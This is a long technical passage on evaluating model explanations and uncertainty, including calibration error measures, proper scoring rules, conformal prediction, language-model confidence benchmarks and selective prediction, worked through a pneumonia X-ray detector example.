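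Ratings are still valid evidence for some claims. A bank that wants to know whether customers are satisfied with its reasons for refusing a loan should ask them. If it wants its staff to catch more of the model's errors, it has to count the errors they catch.

### Whether explanations still need to be faithful

Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness with the deletion score, which often disagrees with other faithfulness metrics. Their results could mean either that faithfulness does not help people or that the deletion score is a poor measure of it. Baer and colleagues knew the true explanation, so they did not depend on such a metric, and they found that large errors in the explanation reduced accuracy. In their task, an accurate heat map was almost necessary for predicting well but did not guarantee it.

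But their simulated AI was always right, so a correct explanation of the AI was also a correct explanation of the task. With real models, the two can differ. Suppose again that the pneumonia detector relies on a hospital's stamp, and nearly all patients whose images carry it have pneumonia. A radiologist given a false heat map that marks the lungs would still do well in forward simulation. She would see a shadow on the lung, predict "pneumonia" and usually match the detector. She would discover the problem only when the detector received images from other hospitals.

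Forward simulation can expose a plausible but false explanation only if the test includes cases where that explanation and what the model actually used lead to different answers. Colin and colleagues' husky task included such cases. The model used the background instead of the animal and was wrong on half the images shown, so participants who relied on their own knowledge of dogs and wolves predicted its answers badly. Heat maps helped more in this task than in either of the others.

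## Whether stated probabilities and intervals match what happens

A heat map may show a radiologist why the detector flagged an X-ray, but not how likely the detector is to be right. She can judge that from its stated confidence, but only if the confidence matches how often the detector has been right. This agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. For example, 85% of all answers with a confidence of 0.85 should be right.

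Weather forecasters compared stated probabilities with outcomes long before machine learning existed. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2023) traces the method to a table that Hallenbeck published in 1920. He grouped six months of forecasts by the stated chance of rain, such as 10% to 20%, and recorded how often it rained in each group. A reliability diagram plots such a table, with stated probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical. The points of a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal. The detector's three points all lie below it, so the detector is overconfident at every level.

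### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between confidence and the share right, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (share of cases in group k) × |share right in group k − average confidence in group k|

| Confidence | Share of X-rays | Share right | Gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
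| 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| All | 1.0 | 0.90 | | 0.050 |

The detector's ECE is 0.05, or five percentage points, but the gap is 0.10 for the least certain answers, where a radiologist probably relies most on the stated confidence. Some testers therefore report the largest gap. Others square the gaps before averaging them and then take the square root, which gives more weight to large gaps. This root mean square (RMS) calibration error is √0.0032 here, or about 0.057.

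The detector's three confidence values already group its answers, but with a real model testers usually have to sort the answers into ranges of confidence, called bins. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) reports that the most popular choice is 15 bins of equal width. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes the alternative, bins that each contain the same number of cases.

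The number of bins can change the ECE a lot. Suppose that 190 of the detector's 200 answers at 0.85 were right, instead of 150. The detector would then be underconfident at 0.85 and overconfident at the other two levels. With ten bins of equal width, the ECE would still be 0.05. With five, all the answers would fall in the bin from 0.8 to 1, where the average confidence is 0.95 and 94% are right. The two kinds of error would mostly cancel out, leaving an ECE of 0.01. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier studies which found that changing the number of bins can reverse which of two models looks better calibrated, so the number of bins can affect purchasing decisions.

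Small samples usually push the ECE up for well-calibrated models. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, chance makes the share of correct predictions in each bin a little higher or lower than the stated confidence, and the ECE counts both as error. A perfectly calibrated detector with the same three confidence values would have an average ECE of about 0.009 on 1,000 X-rays and 0.028 on 100. Using more bins increases this bias because each bin contains fewer cases. If every X-ray had its own bin, the perfectly calibrated detector's ECE would be about 0.09. Roelofs and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 cases and 15 bins, and the ECE was consistently well above zero. With very large samples, the ECE is biased downwards instead, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin partly cancel out.

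Testers also have to choose which probabilities to check. The detector gives a probability for both answers, such as 0.85 for "pneumonia" and 0.15 for "no pneumonia", but the calculation above used only the higher one. Suppose the 200 answers at 0.85 consist of 100 "pneumonia" answers, 60 of them right, and 100 "no pneumonia" answers, 90 of them right. Together, 75% are right, as before. But only 60% of the patients given a 0.85 probability of pneumonia have it, and 10% of those given a 0.15 probability do. The gaps are 0.25 and 0.05, which raises the ECE from 0.05 to 0.06 if the other answers show no such difference between the two diagnoses. A doctor who decides on treatment by the probability of pneumonia needs this second calculation. With 1,000 possible classes, however, averaging over all the stated probabilities can give a very low error simply because nearly all of them are correctly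 close to zero.

A model can also achieve a perfect ECE trivially, by giving the same confidence with every answer. If the detector always gave 0.90, its ECE on these X-rays would be zero, since 90% of its answers are right. A model that assigned every patient the overall rate of pneumonia would score equally well. Neither would help the radiologist decide which patients need a second look. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) therefore plots calibration together with sharpness, a measure of how informative the predictions are.

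### Repairing the calibration error

Debiased estimators subtract the error that chance is expected to add. This is easiest for squared gaps, which chance increases on average by the variance of the share of correct answers. For the 200 answers at 0.85, the estimated variance is 0.75 × 0.25 / 199, or about 0.0009, compared with a squared gap of 0.01. Over all three groups, the correction lowers the detector's RMS error from 0.057 to 0.054. With only 100 X-rays, the correction to the squared error would be about ten times as large.

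Roelofs and colleagues proposed a different estimator, ECE-sweep, which uses bins with equal numbers of cases and keeps adding bins as long as the share of correct predictions never falls from one bin to the next higher one. They reason that a sensible model's accuracy should rise with its confidence, so a dip is probably noise. They also used ECE-sweep and the standard ECE to choose among three methods for correcting the probabilities of ten image classifiers. The choice matched that of a more elaborate reference calculation for seven classifiers with ECE-sweep and for three with the standard ECE. ECE-sweep was better than the debiased estimator for miscalibrated models but worse for perfectly calibrated ones, and in practice testers don't know in advance which kind they have.

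Another defect comes from the definition of the ECE, so more data cannot fix it. A tiny change in a model's probabilities can change the ECE greatly. Suppose that half of all patients have pneumonia and a model gives everyone a probability of 0.5. The model is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is 0. If it instead gives 0.501 to each patient with pneumonia and 0.499 to each patient without, the ECE, calculated separately for each stated value, jumps to 0.499. With bins of equal width, the result depends on whether the number of bins is odd or even, because an even number puts a boundary at 0.5. Błasiok and colleagues use a similar example to show that the ECE is discontinuous. The second model has the worse ECE even though it is more useful, since a threshold of 0.5 would diagnose every patient correctly.

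They propose the distance from calibration as the quantity that testers should be trying to measure:

Distance from calibration = smallest average |f(x) − g(x)| for any perfectly calibrated model g

Here f(x) is the probability the model gives for case x. In the example with 0.499 and 0.501, changing each probability by 0.001 makes the model calibrated, so the distance is at most 0.001. For the detector's confidence in its answers, the distance is 0.05. Lowering the three values to 0.96, 0.90 and 0.75 calibrates it with an average change of 0.05, and no smaller average change would work because the average confidence has to fall from 0.95 to 0.90. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) points out that the measure is continuous, meaning that the distance changes by no more than the average change in the predictions.

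The distance itself is hard to calculate. It depends on which patients receive which probability, not just on the list of probabilities and outcomes, so two models with identical reliability diagrams can have different distances. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that calculating the distance exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast enough for all large problems. The number of cases needed to estimate it also grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible inputs, which makes estimation infeasible for X-rays because so many different images are possible.

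Testers can only put bounds on the true distance. Błasiok and colleagues show that it cannot exceed the binned ECE plus the width of the widest bin. For the detector with ten bins, this upper bound is 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15, which is valid but not very informative. They also identify three measures that track the distance closely enough to serve as substitutes, and recommend two of them for practical use. One is a refined form of binning. The other, Laplace kernel calibration error, compares every pair of cases and gives more weight to pairs with similar probabilities.

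Smooth ECE, by Błasiok and Nakkiran, keeps the reliability diagram but replaces the bins with a moving average. At each confidence level, it averages the differences between outcomes and stated confidence, giving more weight to answers whose confidence is closer to that level. The method sets the width of the averaging window equal to the resulting error, which a search can find quickly, so the tester doesn't have to choose a width. Smooth ECE is again 0.05 for the original detector. It is about 0.04 for the version with 190 right answers at 0.85, which had an ECE of 0.05 with ten bins and 0.01 with five.

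In Błasiok and Nakkiran's own demonstration, the ECE with 15 bins was 0.161 and smooth ECE was 0.138, with an uncertainty of 0.016. The difference is modest, so existing binned figures may not be far off. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that another metric, which uses a fixed width, is also called smooth ECE, and that smooth calibration error is a different measure, so readers still need to check the formula behind a published value.

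### Scoring rules and the Brier decomposition

A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to a forecaster who states the true probability. The Brier score and the log score are both proper scoring rules, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The log score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

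Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right. A model that states 0.75 has an expected Brier score of 0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75² = 0.1875. If it states 0.85, the expected score is 0.1975, which is worse by 0.01, the square of the gap between 0.85 and 0.75. The average absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome is not a proper score, because it rewards exaggeration. Its expected value would be 0.375 for a stated probability of 0.75 but only 0.25 for a stated probability of 1.

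For the detector, take the event to be that its answer is right. At a confidence of 0.99, each right answer costs 0.0001 and each wrong one 0.9801. Adding up all 1,000 answers gives 86.9, so the Brier score is 0.0869. It splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base uncertainty

- Miscalibration is the average squared gap between confidence and the share right: 0.5 × 0.03² + 0.3 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.10² = 0.0032.
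- Resolution is how far the share right in each group differs from the overall 90%: 0.5 × 0.06² + 0.3 × 0² + 0.2 × 0.15² = 0.0063.
- Base uncertainty depends only on the overall share right: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

The total is 0.0032 − 0.0063 + 0.09 = 0.0869. Resolution is what the constant forecast lacks, as the following comparison shows.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
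| 0.99, 0.95 and 0.85 (original) | 0.05 | 0.0869 | 0.320 |
| 0.90 for every answer | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.325 |
| 0.96, 0.90 and 0.75 (corrected) | 0 | 0.0837 | 0.294 |

The ECE prefers the uninformative constant to the original detector. Both proper scores prefer the original, though only by a little, and the corrected version is best on all three. (The corrected values come from the same X-rays that produced the scores, so an honest test would need new ones.)

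The log score penalises confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. For a wrong answer, the log score is 1.9 at a confidence of 0.85 and 4.6 at 0.99, while the Brier score is 0.72 and 0.98. A single wrong answer at a confidence of 1 makes the average log score infinite. That may be appropriate if a doctor would act on such an answer without further tests, but it also means that one mislabelled X-ray can determine which model ranks higher.

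Neither score measures calibration alone. In an example from Błasiok and colleagues, a forecaster who always gives a fair coin a 0.5 chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25. For the same reason, Brier scores from different test sets are hard to compare. A perfectly calibrated model that gives the same confidence to every answer scores 0.09 if it is right 90% of the time and 0.24 if it is right 60% of the time. Resolution depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which other indicators measure.

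### Intervals for numerical predictions

Many models return a number instead of a class. Suppose a model estimates the diameter of a shadow on an X-ray and gives a 90% interval of 20 to 30 mm. The basic check is coverage, which for intervals means the share that contain the true value. Over many X-rays, 90% of the intervals should contain the true diameter.

Coverage is as easy to satisfy trivially as the ECE. A model could give an absurdly wide interval for nine X-rays in ten and an impossible one for the tenth, and its coverage would be exactly 90%. Testers therefore also report the average width. The interval score combines the two:

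Interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the true value lies outside the interval

Here α is the permitted share of misses, 0.1 for a 90% interval. The interval from 20 to 30 mm scores 10 if the true diameter is 25 mm, and 10 + 20 × 2 = 50 if it is 32 mm. An interval from 10 to 40 mm would score 30 in both cases. Lower scores are better, and the best strategy is to give an interval with a 5% chance that the true value falls below it and a 5% chance that it falls above it.

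Some models return a whole probability distribution. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the Brier score for the question "Is the diameter at most z?", added up over every possible z:

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1(z ≥ y)]² dz

F(z) is the stated probability of a value up to z, y is the true value, and 1(z ≥ y) is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. If a model spreads its probability evenly between 20 and 30 mm, its CRPS is 0.83 mm for a true diameter of 25 mm and 5.33 mm for 32 mm. A model that gives 25 mm a probability of 1 would score 0 mm and 7 mm for the same true diameters, because the CRPS of a single number is its absolute error. Both the CRPS and the interval score are in the units of the prediction, so a score for shadows in millimetres can't be compared with a score for blood pressure.

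Intervals can have good average coverage but still be too wide for some cases and too narrow for others. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) tries to detect this by sorting questions by their true answer, splitting them into bins and comparing each bin's coverage with the stated level. The final score is the RMS difference, averaged over several confidence levels. But sorting by the true answer penalises even a perfectly calibrated forecaster, who will miss some extreme values, because these misses collect in the lowest and highest bins. Grouping by something known before the outcome, such as the patient's age or the predicted diameter, avoids this problem.

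### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction turns the output of almost any model into intervals with a guaranteed average coverage. For the shadow model and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. Set aside cases with known answers that played no part in training, for example 99 X-rays. These form the calibration set.
2. Calculate the size of the model's error on each of them.
3. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest, say 6 mm. With n cases, the rank is (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up.
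4. For every new X-ray, give the model's estimate plus or minus 6 mm.

The guarantee holds if the new X-ray comes from the same mix of cases as the other 99. Its error is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This is true however accurate the model is, so a poor model still gets valid intervals, but they are wider.

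For a classifier, the method produces a set of possible labels. The error on a case is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true label. If the detector's 1,000 test X-rays serve as the calibration set, the 901st smallest error is 0.85, so the set for a new X-ray contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. The set has one label when the detector's answer has a probability of 0.99 or 0.95, and both labels when the probability is 0.85. A set with both labels always contains the true one, but it shows the radiologist only that the detector's answer is uncertain.

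The guarantee is an average over patients. If coverage is 95% for 900 adults and 45% for 100 children, overall coverage is 90% and the guarantee still holds. Because the margin is 6 mm for every image, the intervals are also probably too wide for sharp images and too narrow for blurred ones. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so with one particular set of 99 X-rays, coverage on future patients will usually lie between about 84% and 95%.

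Testers can adjust the margin to the estimated difficulty of each image. They can also run the method separately for each group, which restores the 90% average within that group. Each group needs at least nine calibration cases for a 90% interval and many more for a stable one, and someone has to decide beforehand which groups matter. A guarantee for each individual patient is impossible without further assumptions, because patients with exactly the same characteristics are too rare to supply a calibration set. No version of the guarantee holds if the new patients differ from the calibration cases, as they may at another hospital.

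### The GUM's approach

The GUM, metrology's standard for uncertainty, starts from the causes of doubt instead of a record of past errors. The metrologist writes down how the result depends on its inputs, assigns a standard uncertainty to each input and calculates the effect on the result. For independent inputs,

u² = Σ (effect of a unit change in input i × uncertainty of input i)²

Suppose a technician measures the shadow by hand as 50 pixels wide, with an uncertainty of 1 pixel, and each pixel corresponds to 0.5 mm, with an uncertainty of 0.01 mm. The estimated diameter is then 50 × 0.5 = 25 mm. The pixel count contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 mm to the uncertainty and the scale contributes 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 mm, so u = √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.7 mm. Doubling u gives an interval of about 25 ± 1.4 mm, with roughly 95% coverage if the errors follow a bell curve.

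The uncertainty of an input may come from repeated readings or from other knowledge, such as the manufacturer's certificate, so the technician does not need a collection of shadows with known diameters. Unlike conformal prediction, the method also gives a result specific to this measurement. But the list of causes of uncertainty must be complete. If the technician forgets that the patient moved, the interval will be too narrow, which a coverage test would reveal but the calculation will not.

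A neural network has no comparable list. Its developers can calculate how pixel noise affects the output, but that leaves out errors in what the network has learned and its use on unsuitable patients. PTB describes the established approach as bottom-up, starting from an understanding of the physics, whereas data-driven methods work from the top down. PTB tried one data-driven method on an instrument that measures the shape of lenses. A group of neural networks reconstructed the lens surface, and their stated uncertainty grew as researchers introduced larger errors into the instrument's settings. The uncertainty should grow in this case, but the increase alone does not show that the stated uncertainty was the right size.

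### PTB's benchmark for deep regression

To check the size, researchers at PTB built test problems with a known answer. Schmähling, Martin and Elster (2021), in *A framework for benchmarking uncertainty in deep regression*, generate data from a known formula plus random noise:

y = γ₁G₁(x) + γ₂G₂(x) + … + noise

The tester can make the functions G as complicated as they like, for example by using high-frequency sine waves. A neural network receives only the data, while the reference method is also given the functions G and the size of the noise, and has to estimate only the weights γ. Standard statistics then gives the reference method intervals with exactly 95% coverage. Schmähling and colleagues prove that an unbiased method with a smaller stated uncertainty than the reference understates its own typical error. A network with a smaller stated uncertainty than the reference is therefore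 biased, overconfident or both.

The researchers tested two families of methods. Ensembles train many networks, here 120, and use the spread of their answers as the uncertainty. Dropout methods run a single network repeatedly, switching off random parts each time, and use the spread of its answers. For each problem, the researchers repeatedly generated new training data (50 times for the sine waves), retrained the networks and counted how often the true value lay within 1.96 times the stated uncertainty of the prediction. This measures coverage at a chosen input, because an average over all inputs could hide poor coverage there.

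On the sine waves, all the networks' errors grew with frequency. Dropout's uncertainty estimates hardly grew, so their coverage fell far below 95%. Two of the ensemble types, one of which trained each network on a different random sample of the data, had coverage near 95%, but at high frequencies their intervals became too wide and coverage rose to almost 100%. Outside the range of the training data, the ensembles still did fairly well on the sine waves, but every deep-learning method had poor coverage on a problem with several input variables.

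With 50 runs, a method whose true coverage is 95% can easily score anywhere from 89% to 100%. The networks were also small, and the problems were simple compared with X-rays. Good coverage over repeated training also does not ensure that the one network a buyer gets will produce intervals that contain the truth for 95% of its inputs. The benchmark is most useful for ruling methods out, because there is no obvious reason to trust a method on harder problems if it is overconfident on sine waves, where the true values are known.

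### Confidence in language models

A language model can state its confidence in an answer, for example by adding "80%". The best-known calibration figures come from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. All the models tested had RMS calibration errors above 70%, compared with 5.7% for the example detector. The models typically gave wrong answers with high confidence.

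Part of this is due to how the questions were chosen. Phan and colleagues tried each candidate question on leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. If a model answers 90% of a broad set of questions correctly and states 90% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated on that set. But if testers keep only the questions it got wrong, its calibration error on those questions is 90%. The figures are therefore good evidence that the models failed to recognise questions beyond their ability, but they are a poor guide to how far a user can trust the models' stated confidence on ordinary questions.

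They are also out of date. The RMS error is at least the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so a model that states 85% confidence on average and is right 10% of the time has an error of at least 75%. Accuracy has since risen a great deal, and Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% on the same benchmark. Even if that model claimed complete certainty for every answer, its error would be only 44.5%. A model's calibration error can therefore fall because it answers more questions correctly, even if it is no better at judging its own answers.

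*ConfidenceBench* (2026) provides newer figures for 15 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, answering 82.7% of questions correctly, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence each time. A human tester answered 70.5% of questions correctly but scored 0.105, within the top three. Stating 70.5% confidence for every answer would have given the tester a score of about 0.208, so the tester must generally have been much more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

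*ConfidenceBench* measures calibration with the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy and resolution, so Claude Opus 4.6 may not be the best calibrated model in the narrower sense. On the benchmark's questions meant to be unknowable, models tended to state 25% confidence but were right far more often. Whether a language model looks overconfident or underconfident therefore depends partly on the questions.

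Measured calibration also depends on how correctness is judged. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) asks models for their confidence in 398 mathematical proofs and compares it with whether an automatic verifier accepts each proof. A model is well calibrated on this test if its confidence matches how often the verifier accepts the proofs, which may differ from how often they are correct if the verifier makes mistakes.

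A low calibration error does not mean that a model rarely makes things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives two extreme cases. A model that always answers wrongly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while one that always answers correctly with 0% confidence has an error of 100%. Users who ignore the stated confidence would be much better off with the second model.

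## Whether uncertainty picks out the errors

A radiologist who has time to check only 200 of the detector's 1,000 answers needs those 200 to include as many of its 100 errors as possible. The detector's confidence values don't have to be accurate probabilities for this. In selective prediction, the model answers the cases with the highest confidence and a person handles the rest. Coverage here means the share of cases the model answers (for intervals, it meant the share that contain the true value). Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

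| Confidence of the answers kept | Coverage | Errors among them | Selective risk | Errors as a share of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50% | 20 | 4% | 2% |
| 0.99 and 0.95 | 80% | 50 | 6.25% | 5% |
| All | 100% | 100 | 10% | 10% |

Handing the 200 least certain X-rays to the radiologist lowers the detector's error rate from 10% to 6.25%, but the clinic may not make fewer mistakes overall. The detector gets 50 of those 200 wrong, so the handover helps only if the radiologist gets fewer than 50 wrong, and the images may be hard for her too. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) sends such images for separate review and does not count them as diagnosed. The usual scores for selective prediction also leave out the reviewer's errors.

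### Scoring the ranking

The most common score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For error detection, it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The detector's 900 right and 100 wrong answers form 90,000 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 51,900 pairs, and 25,200 are ties, so the AUROC is (51,900 + 12,600)/90,000, or about 0.72.

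The AUROC takes no account of how many errors there are. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, point out that a method can raise its AUROC by making the classifier worse, if the additional errors are easy to detect. Suppose an inferior version of the detector gets another 100 of the X-rays at 0.85 wrong and is otherwise identical:

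| | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 90% | 0.72 | 0.0524 | 0.0305 |
| Inferior version | 80% | 0.87 | 0.0632 | 0.0405 |

The inferior version makes the same errors at 50% and 80% coverage and more errors at 100%, so nobody should prefer it, yet its AUROC is much higher. The last two columns, where lower is better, rank the detectors correctly. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. The area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) averages the last column of the first table instead, so it divides the errors by all cases and not only by those the model answers. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed the AUGRC and showed how it depends on accuracy a and the AUROC:

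AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

For the detector, this is 0.283 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.005 = 0.0305. Averaged over all levels of coverage, about 3% of patients would get a wrong answer that nobody checks. Under this formula, the AUGRC improves whenever accuracy or the AUROC improves and the other stays the same.

The AURC lacks this property because it weights high-confidence errors heavily. An error ranked first among 1,000 answers adds about 11 times as much to the AURC as one ranked in the middle, but only twice as much to the AUGRC. Traub and colleagues found a case on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, in which the AURC gave a better score to the method with both the lower accuracy and the worse ranking. This result was due to a handful of confident errors on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

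Jaeger and colleagues recommended the AURC as the main score in 2022, and several of them then worked with Traub on its replacement, the AUGRC. Switching to the AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets. However, the AURC's weight on confident errors suits some uses. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) keeps a version of the AURC because it focuses on low coverage, where the AUGRC gives risk less weight. In that study, the two scores ranked methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. A clinic that already knows it can check 20% of its X-rays can use the selective risk at 80% coverage instead of either area.

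The AURC can also depend on details that few readers would check, such as the order in which the data file lists answers with equal confidence. Half of the detector's answers have a confidence of exactly 0.99. The AURC is 0.023 if the right answers come first within each tied group and 0.128 if the wrong ones do. *ShiftGuard* (2026) avoids this problem by averaging over all orders of the tied answers, which gives the 0.052 in the table. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns that when testers train and test a model on five different splits of the data, pooling the five sets of answers can give a noticeably different AURC from averaging the five separate values.

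### Ranking and calibration

A model can have calibrated confidence values that are useless for finding errors, or badly calibrated values that find every error.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 for every answer | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.60 for every right answer, 0.55 for every wrong one | 0.415 | 1 |
| 0.99, 0.95 and 0.85 (original) | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| 0.96, 0.90 and 0.75 (corrected) | 0 | 0.72 |

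With the values in the second row, a clinic could catch all 100 errors by checking every answer below 0.60, although the 0.60 can't be read as a probability. The last two rows show that correcting the detector's probabilities does not change its ranking.

Uncertainty methods also rank differently on calibration and error detection when tested on real X-rays. *Benchmarking Uncertainty and its Disentanglement in multi-label Chest X-Ray Classification* (Baur, Samek and Ma, 2025) compares 13 methods on two types of network. With one of these, a ResNet, SWAG had the smallest maximum calibration error but was one of the two worst methods at separating right answers from wrong ones. Evidential deep learning had an ECE of 0.4, while nearly all the others were below 0.04, but it was not unusually poor at finding errors.

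Rabanser and Papernot (2025) conclude in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that the usual corrections do little for selective prediction because they rescale the confidence values and rarely reorder them. A correction that uses more information can help. In the earlier example, 90% of the "no pneumonia" answers at 0.85 were right, but only 60% of the "pneumonia" answers at the same value were. If the developers calibrate the two diagnoses separately, the detector can hand over the 100 doubtful "pneumonia" answers first, which lowers its selective risk at 90% coverage from 8.3% to 6.7%.

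This may partly explain why good calibration and good ranking often occur together in clinical data. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) examined predictions of 25 clinical conditions. Selective prediction brought smaller gains or made the results worse where the probabilities for patients who had the condition were badly calibrated. The model may also be weak on rare conditions, which would harm both calibration and ranking.

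Even the best possible confidence score would usually miss some errors. If a model is 90% accurate, a perfect ranking of its answers by confidence would leave no errors up to 90% coverage. But if two X-rays look identical and only one of the patients has pneumonia, no score can tell which answer is wrong. Rabanser and Papernot therefore attribute the shortfall from a perfect ranking only partly to the ranking itself. Other causes include label noise, the model's limits and the size of the test set. An AUROC of 0.72 may reflect difficult images more than poor confidence values.

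### Detecting unusual inputs

A detector built for adult X-rays may report a confidence of 0.99 on a child's X-ray, so low confidence alone is not enough to flag unusual inputs. Out-of-distribution detection tries to identify inputs unlike the model's training data. One approach measures how far the model's internal numbers for a new image are from those for the training images. To test a detection method, testers mix ordinary and unusual inputs and calculate another AUROC, which here is the probability that a random unusual input has a higher uncertainty score than a random ordinary one.

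The other usual score is the false positive rate at 95% detection. The tester sets the threshold to flag 95% of the unusual inputs, then measures the share of ordinary inputs that are also flagged. If the detector flags 95 of 100 children's X-rays and 300 of 1,000 adults' X-rays, the score is 30%. Some researchers instead set the threshold to accept 95% of the ordinary inputs and report the share of unusual inputs that are also accepted, so readers have to check which definition a study uses.

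Neither score depends on how common unusual inputs are, but the radiologist's workload does. If only 100 of 10,000 X-rays come from children, the same threshold flags 95 of them along with 2,970 from adults. Only about 3% of the flagged images would then be of children.

The results depend heavily on which unusual inputs the tester chooses. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) mixed ordinary photographs with ones artificially corrupted at severity level two. The Mahalanobis method, which measures distance from the training images, ranked first of 18 methods. But it was the only one whose training included corruptions of that level, and its advantage disappeared at level three. Another method based on a similar idea came last, with an AUROC of 0.675.

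Jaeger and colleagues object to the task itself. A classifier that distinguishes apes from bears might correctly answer "ape" for a picture of an ape species missing from its training data. A method gets credit on the usual test for flagging this picture, even though the classifier made no error, and for accepting an ordinary picture that the classifier gets wrong. When Jaeger and colleagues scored methods by the errors they caught, across many kinds of distribution shift, the best overall was the simplest, which uses the highest class probability, as the detector's confidence does.

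Counting errors is the better test if the purpose is to prevent wrong diagnoses on inputs the model can in principle classify. But a picture of a knee has no right answer for a pneumonia detector, and a hospital may want to know that an X-ray is outside the intended scope even if the model's answer happens to be right. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) therefore uses two scores with separate thresholds, one for likely errors and one for unusual inputs. Its version of the AURC takes the best pair of thresholds at each level of coverage. This figure is optimistic because a hospital must choose its thresholds before it knows which answers are wrong.

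### Noise and lack of knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as a blurred X-ray. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, for example because its training data contained few patients with a rare disease. According to Baur and colleagues, a method that could separate the two would help a clinic decide whether to take another image (if the uncertainty is aleatoric) or ask an expert and collect more training data (if it is epistemic).

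The standard way to separate them needs several predictions for the same input, for example from an ensemble of networks. It uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. For two classes, entropy ranges from 0 bits, when one class has a probability of 1, to 1 bit, when both have 0.5.

Total uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction

Aleatoric part = average entropy of the individual predictions

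Epistemic part = total − aleatoric part

| Probability of pneumonia from two networks | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The epistemic part of the uncertainty measures how much the networks disagree. If both give a probability of 0.99 for a child's X-ray, this part is zero, even though neither network has learned anything about children.

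Mucsányi and colleagues tested whether the epistemic and aleatoric parts of uncertainty measure different things. On ImageNet, the two had a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.99 for all 12 methods that produce both, so an image with a high value for one usually had a high value for the other. Some correlation is inevitable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but they estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They obtained a correlation of only 0.15 by combining two unrelated methods, Mahalanobis for the epistemic part and an ordinary network's confidence for the aleatoric part.

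Baur and colleagues repeated the exercise with a large public collection of chest X-rays labelled for 14 findings. Their tests included three that measure what the uncertainty picks out:

| Test | What high uncertainty should pick out | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual inputs (epistemic) | X-rays with added noise, blur, masks and similar changes | 0.55 to 0.99 |
| Uncertain labels (aleatoric) | Findings that the dataset marks as uncertain | 0.58 to 0.62 for most methods |
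| Errors | The model's wrong answers | 0.70 to 0.75 for most methods |

These figures slightly overstate how well the methods did, because Baur and colleagues calculated total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for each method and reported whichever did best. Even so, no method was much better than chance at finding the uncertain labels.

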